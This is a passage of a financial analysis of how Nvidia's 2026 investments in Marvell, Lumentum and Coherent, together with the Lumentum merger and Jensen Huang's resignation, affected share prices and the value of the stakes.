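Marvell's share price more than tripled between late March and mid-June, then lost over half its value by December.

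| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | About $87.80 | Last close before the Nvidia deal |
| 31 March | $99.05 | Nvidia's investment |
| 17 June | About $300 | Last few days before Marvell joined the S&P 500 |
| 6 October | $296.69 during trading | Marvell's investor day |
| 28 October | About $251.60 | Last close before reports of merger talks |
| 30 October | $196.40 | Last close before the merger announcement |
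| 4 November | $159.80 | Two days after the announcement |
| 2 December | $143.90 during trading | The day after quarterly results |

The June figure comes from Marvell's market value of about $264 billion, reported in *Marvell Technology S&P 500 Entry Backed by Nvidia's $2bn Bet* (Holloway, 2026). By then the shares had risen 297% in a year. Marvell had raised its forecasts in May, and Jensen Huang had called it the next trillion-dollar company in early June. *Marvell Keep Surging After Nvidia CEO Calls It the Next Trillion-Dollar Company* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that traders treated Huang's remark "as gospel".

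Joining the S&P 500 on 22 June probably also lifted Marvell's shares, because index funds had to buy them. Nvidia's investment may have made Marvell more prominent, but the company had been eligible for the index for years.

Much of the summer's share price movement affected the whole industry. Chip shares fell sharply around the start of July, and Marvell rose with the rest of the sector when it recovered on 6 July, according to StockStory's *Marvell Technology and NXP Semiconductors Shares Are Soaring* (2026). In August Marvell set the exercise price of Google's warrant at $206.58. Companies often set exercise prices close to the market price, so Marvell's shares had probably fallen about 30% since mid-June.

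The Google agreement's effect on the shares is hard to tell. It gave investors a reason to expect more custom-chip sales, but they had to weigh this against the new shares Google could receive. Most of those shares depend on very large orders, so the agreement was probably good news overall. By 2 December, however, Marvell's share price would have had to rise 44% before Google could profit from exercising the warrant.

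Marvell's shares recovered in September and early October. On 21 September they rose 6.1% after the company announced demonstrations of new optical products. StockStory's *Marvell Technology (MRVL) Shares Skyrocket, What You Need To Know* (2026) also credited a rally in chip shares, helped by progress in US-China talks and lower oil prices. At its investor day on 6 October, Marvell set a revenue goal of $20 billion for the year to January 2028. The shares reached $296.69 that day, up from $270.90 at the open, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell Technology surges 9.5%, adding $23 billion in one session* (2026).

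### What the Lumentum merger did to the price

News reports valued Marvell very differently around the merger because they used share prices from different days. At the 28 October price used in the offer, about $251.60 a share, Marvell was worth about $221 billion. The $172.2 billion that Dina cited is from 30 October, when the shares closed at $196.40, according to *Marvell’s $115 Billion Deal Has Lost More Than a Third* (Ehsan, 2026). Dividing $172.2 billion by a rounded share count gives a slightly lower price of $190.

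Marvell's shares fell 22% in the two trading days before the official announcement. Reports of the talks probably caused much of the fall, though other news may have contributed. Shareholders had reason to be wary of a deal that would give a third of the combined company to Lumentum's owners.

The first reaction on 2 November was milder. Before the market opened, Marvell was down 3% and Lumentum 6%, while Coherent was up 2%, according to *Marvell Slides 3%, Lumentum Drops 6% on $115 Billion All-Stock Merger Deal* (Moadel, 2026). Some investors may have expected Nvidia to buy more lasers from Coherent if Lumentum, its other main supplier, merged with Marvell.

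By 4 November, Marvell's shares were 18.6% below their last price before the announcement. A fund that holds a broad range of chip shares fell 11.2% over the same week, about 7 percentage points less. But Coherent, which had no part in the merger, also fell 18.6%. Investors may have become more worried about optical companies, so the announcement may not explain the whole difference.

Investors also doubted that the merger would go ahead on the agreed terms, or that Marvell's share price would hold. On 4 November Lumentum's shares closed at $626.75, almost 13% below the value of the Marvell stock that shareholders would receive for each one. According to Ehsan, if regulators block the deal, Marvell will owe $3.2 billion, the lower of its two termination fees. That is about $3.65 per Marvell share.

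EconoTimes' *Marvell Market Value Falls $140 Billion, Cutting Lumentum Deal’s Implied Value* (2026) reports a much larger loss than the merger can explain. Marvell's market value fell by roughly $93 billion from 28 October to early December, when its shares traded at about $146. A $140 billion loss implies a starting share price of about $306, close to the highs of June and October, so the figure includes declines from before anyone reported the merger talks.

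### Strong results and a falling share price

Marvell's results on 1 December did not stop the decline. Net income for the quarter to October was $693 million, more than double the previous quarter's and well above the $583 million analysts expected, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). It was 64% lower than a year earlier only because the year-earlier figure included a $1.83 billion gain from selling a business. Revenue was within $2 million of expectations.

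Marvell's data-centre revenue rose 75% to $2.65 billion, and the company expected it to more than double year on year in the following quarter. It forecast total revenue of $3.9 billion for that quarter, $150 million above analysts' average estimate. It also raised its revenue goal for the year ending January 2028 to more than $22 billion.

The shares still fell 6% the next morning, to $143.90. Moadel (2026), in *Marvell Falls 6% Despite Raised Outlook as Jefferies Cuts Price Target*, attributed the fall to doubts about the long-term targets tied to Lumentum. Marvell had projected combined revenue of $115 billion for the year to January 2031, about five times its own goal for the year to January 2028. Vivek Arya of Bank of America called the targets "too aggressive". Marvell also now expected to complete the merger by the end of 2027, rather than in the first half of 2028 as it had announced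 a month before.

Analysts' price targets, their estimates of where a share will trade in about a year, fell after the shares did. The average target for Marvell was $321.87 in early November, when the shares traded at half that price. Ehsan thought many of those targets predated the merger. On 2 December the investment bank Jefferies cut its target from $450 to $250, and Wells Fargo set one of $220. Because the targets changed so much in a month, they are a poor measure of what Nvidia's investment was worth.

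### Which gains came from Nvidia

Marvell's clearest gain from Nvidia was the extra 7% to 10% its shares rose on 31 March, worth about $6 to $9 a share. Its rise in early June is also plainly connected to Nvidia, since it followed Huang's remark. But that rise is weaker evidence for the partnership, because by December Marvell was worth less than half its mid-June value.

Marvell's shares were up 70% for the year on 2 December, and nearly all of that increase came after the Nvidia deal. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks large chip companies, was up 35.9%, according to EconoTimes. If Marvell had only matched the index, its shares would have traded at about $115 in early December, some $29 lower than they did. The gain on 31 March could account for a fifth to a third of that difference, assuming it lasted. Some of the rest could be due to a high beta, meaning that Marvell's shares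 tend to rise more than the industry's in a good year.

Marvell's own growth explains more of the rise in its share price, which was 64% between the day before the Nvidia deal and 2 December. If Marvell meets its latest forecast, its revenue will reach about $12.2 billion in the year to January 2027, up 49% from the year before. Investors were therefore paying only slightly more for each dollar of Marvell's annual sales in December than in March.

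Nvidia may have contributed a good deal to that growth as a customer, and its GPUs create demand for many more of Marvell's optical parts. But that demand did not depend on Nvidia owning Marvell shares, so it is not a return on the $2 billion.

By early December Marvell had not attributed any increase in its forecasts to NVLink orders, so the 31 March share-price rise still mainly reflected investors' hopes for the partnership.

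### Why Nvidia's shares show so little

Nvidia's 5.6% rise on 31 March added about $220 billion to its market value, nearly three times Marvell's market value the day before. Its $2 billion investment for a 2.4% stake in Marvell cannot have caused an increase that large.

The market's rise explains most or all of the increase in Nvidia's shares. If Nvidia had a beta of 2, investors would have expected a rise of 5.8%, slightly more than the actual one. A beta of 1 would imply a rise of 2.9%, leaving 2.7% unexplained, or more than $100 billion, which is larger than Marvell's market value. Investors may have thought NVLink Fusion would protect some of Nvidia's future sales, but ordinary news about AI spending could easily have had the same effect on Nvidia's shares.

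Nvidia's direct gain on the stake was tiny. By the close on 31 March, it had made about $157 million on paper, or less than one cent per Nvidia share. Nvidia's net income in a typical quarter of 2026 was about $60 billion, so about three days of profit would cover the $2 billion cost of the stake.

The effect of the stakes is not much easier to see over a longer period. Nvidia's shares closed at $166.19 on 12 November, within 1% of their price on the day before the Marvell deal, even though its quarterly operating income rose from $53.5 billion to $77.5 billion over roughly the same period. If the share price hardly reflected $24 billion of extra quarterly profit, one cannot infer the effect of three small stakes from it.

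#### Huang's resignation

Huang's resignation in November had a much bigger effect on the share price. Nvidia confirmed on 12 November that he had resigned as president, chief executive and board member, with immediate effect. The board began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company, and appointed Harvey Jones, a former chief executive of Synopsys, as its first chair.

Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% when trading opened that day and closed 4.34% lower, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 fell only 0.35%, so the wider market explains little of the decline. AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5% as investors looked for companies that might benefit. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Bernstein, a research firm, halved its price target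 for Nvidia.

By the close, Nvidia had lost about $180 billion of market value in a day, 30 times what it had paid for its stakes in Lumentum, Coherent and Marvell. Over the five trading days to 13 November, its shares fell 12.75% while the main indexes rose, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The resignation was probably not the only cause, because some of that fall came before the announcement. The shares had already dropped from an October record amid worries about the high prices of AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026).

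### What the three stakes are worth

The table values Nvidia's preferred stock as if Nvidia had converted it into common shares. The prices come from different dates, so the sum of the values is not what the three stakes were worth on any one day.

| | Marvell | Lumentum | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Common shares | 21,778,000 | 2,876,415 | 7,788,161 |
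| Cost per share | $91.84 | $695.31 | $256.80 |
| Share price used | $143.90 | $626.75 | About $258 |
| Date of price | 2 December 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Early March 2026 |
| Value | $3.13 billion | $1.80 billion | About $2.01 billion |
| Gain or loss | $1.13 billion gain | $0.20 billion loss | Almost none |

At $143.90 a share, the Marvell stake was still worth 57% more than Nvidia had paid, despite the autumn's losses. It had been worth about $6.5 billion in mid-June. InTickers' *Marvell Technology, Inc. (MRVL) Stock Analysis* lists a share price of $161.45 for 4 December, which would make the stake worth $3.5 billion. But the early-December offer value in EconoTimes implies a price of roughly $146, so $143.90 is the safer figure.

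Nvidia had a paper loss on its Lumentum shares, even though Lumentum's business was growing quickly and Marvell had offered a large premium for the company. Nvidia would lose about 7% if it exchanged those shares on the merger terms with Marvell's stock at $143.90.

After the merger, Nvidia's 34.7 million Marvell shares would be worth about $5 billion at the same price, compared with the $4 billion it paid. Two of Nvidia's three investments would then depend on Marvell's share price.

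The Coherent figure dates from around the time Nvidia invested, so it is a poor guide to the stake's value in December. Every $10 change in Coherent's share price changes that value by about $78 million.

For Nvidia, a steady supply of parts could matter more than any of these gains. If a shortage of lasers had cut its sales by 1% in the October quarter, it would have lost almost $1.2 billion of revenue. At a gross margin of about 75%, that is nearly $900 million of gross profit, almost as much as its combined paper gain on Marvell and Lumentum. The loss would be much smaller if customers just bought the equipment a few months later.

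Investors could not reliably value that protection in 2026 because they did not know how many lasers Nvidia had reserved. Nvidia's accounts also would not show a shortage it had avoided.
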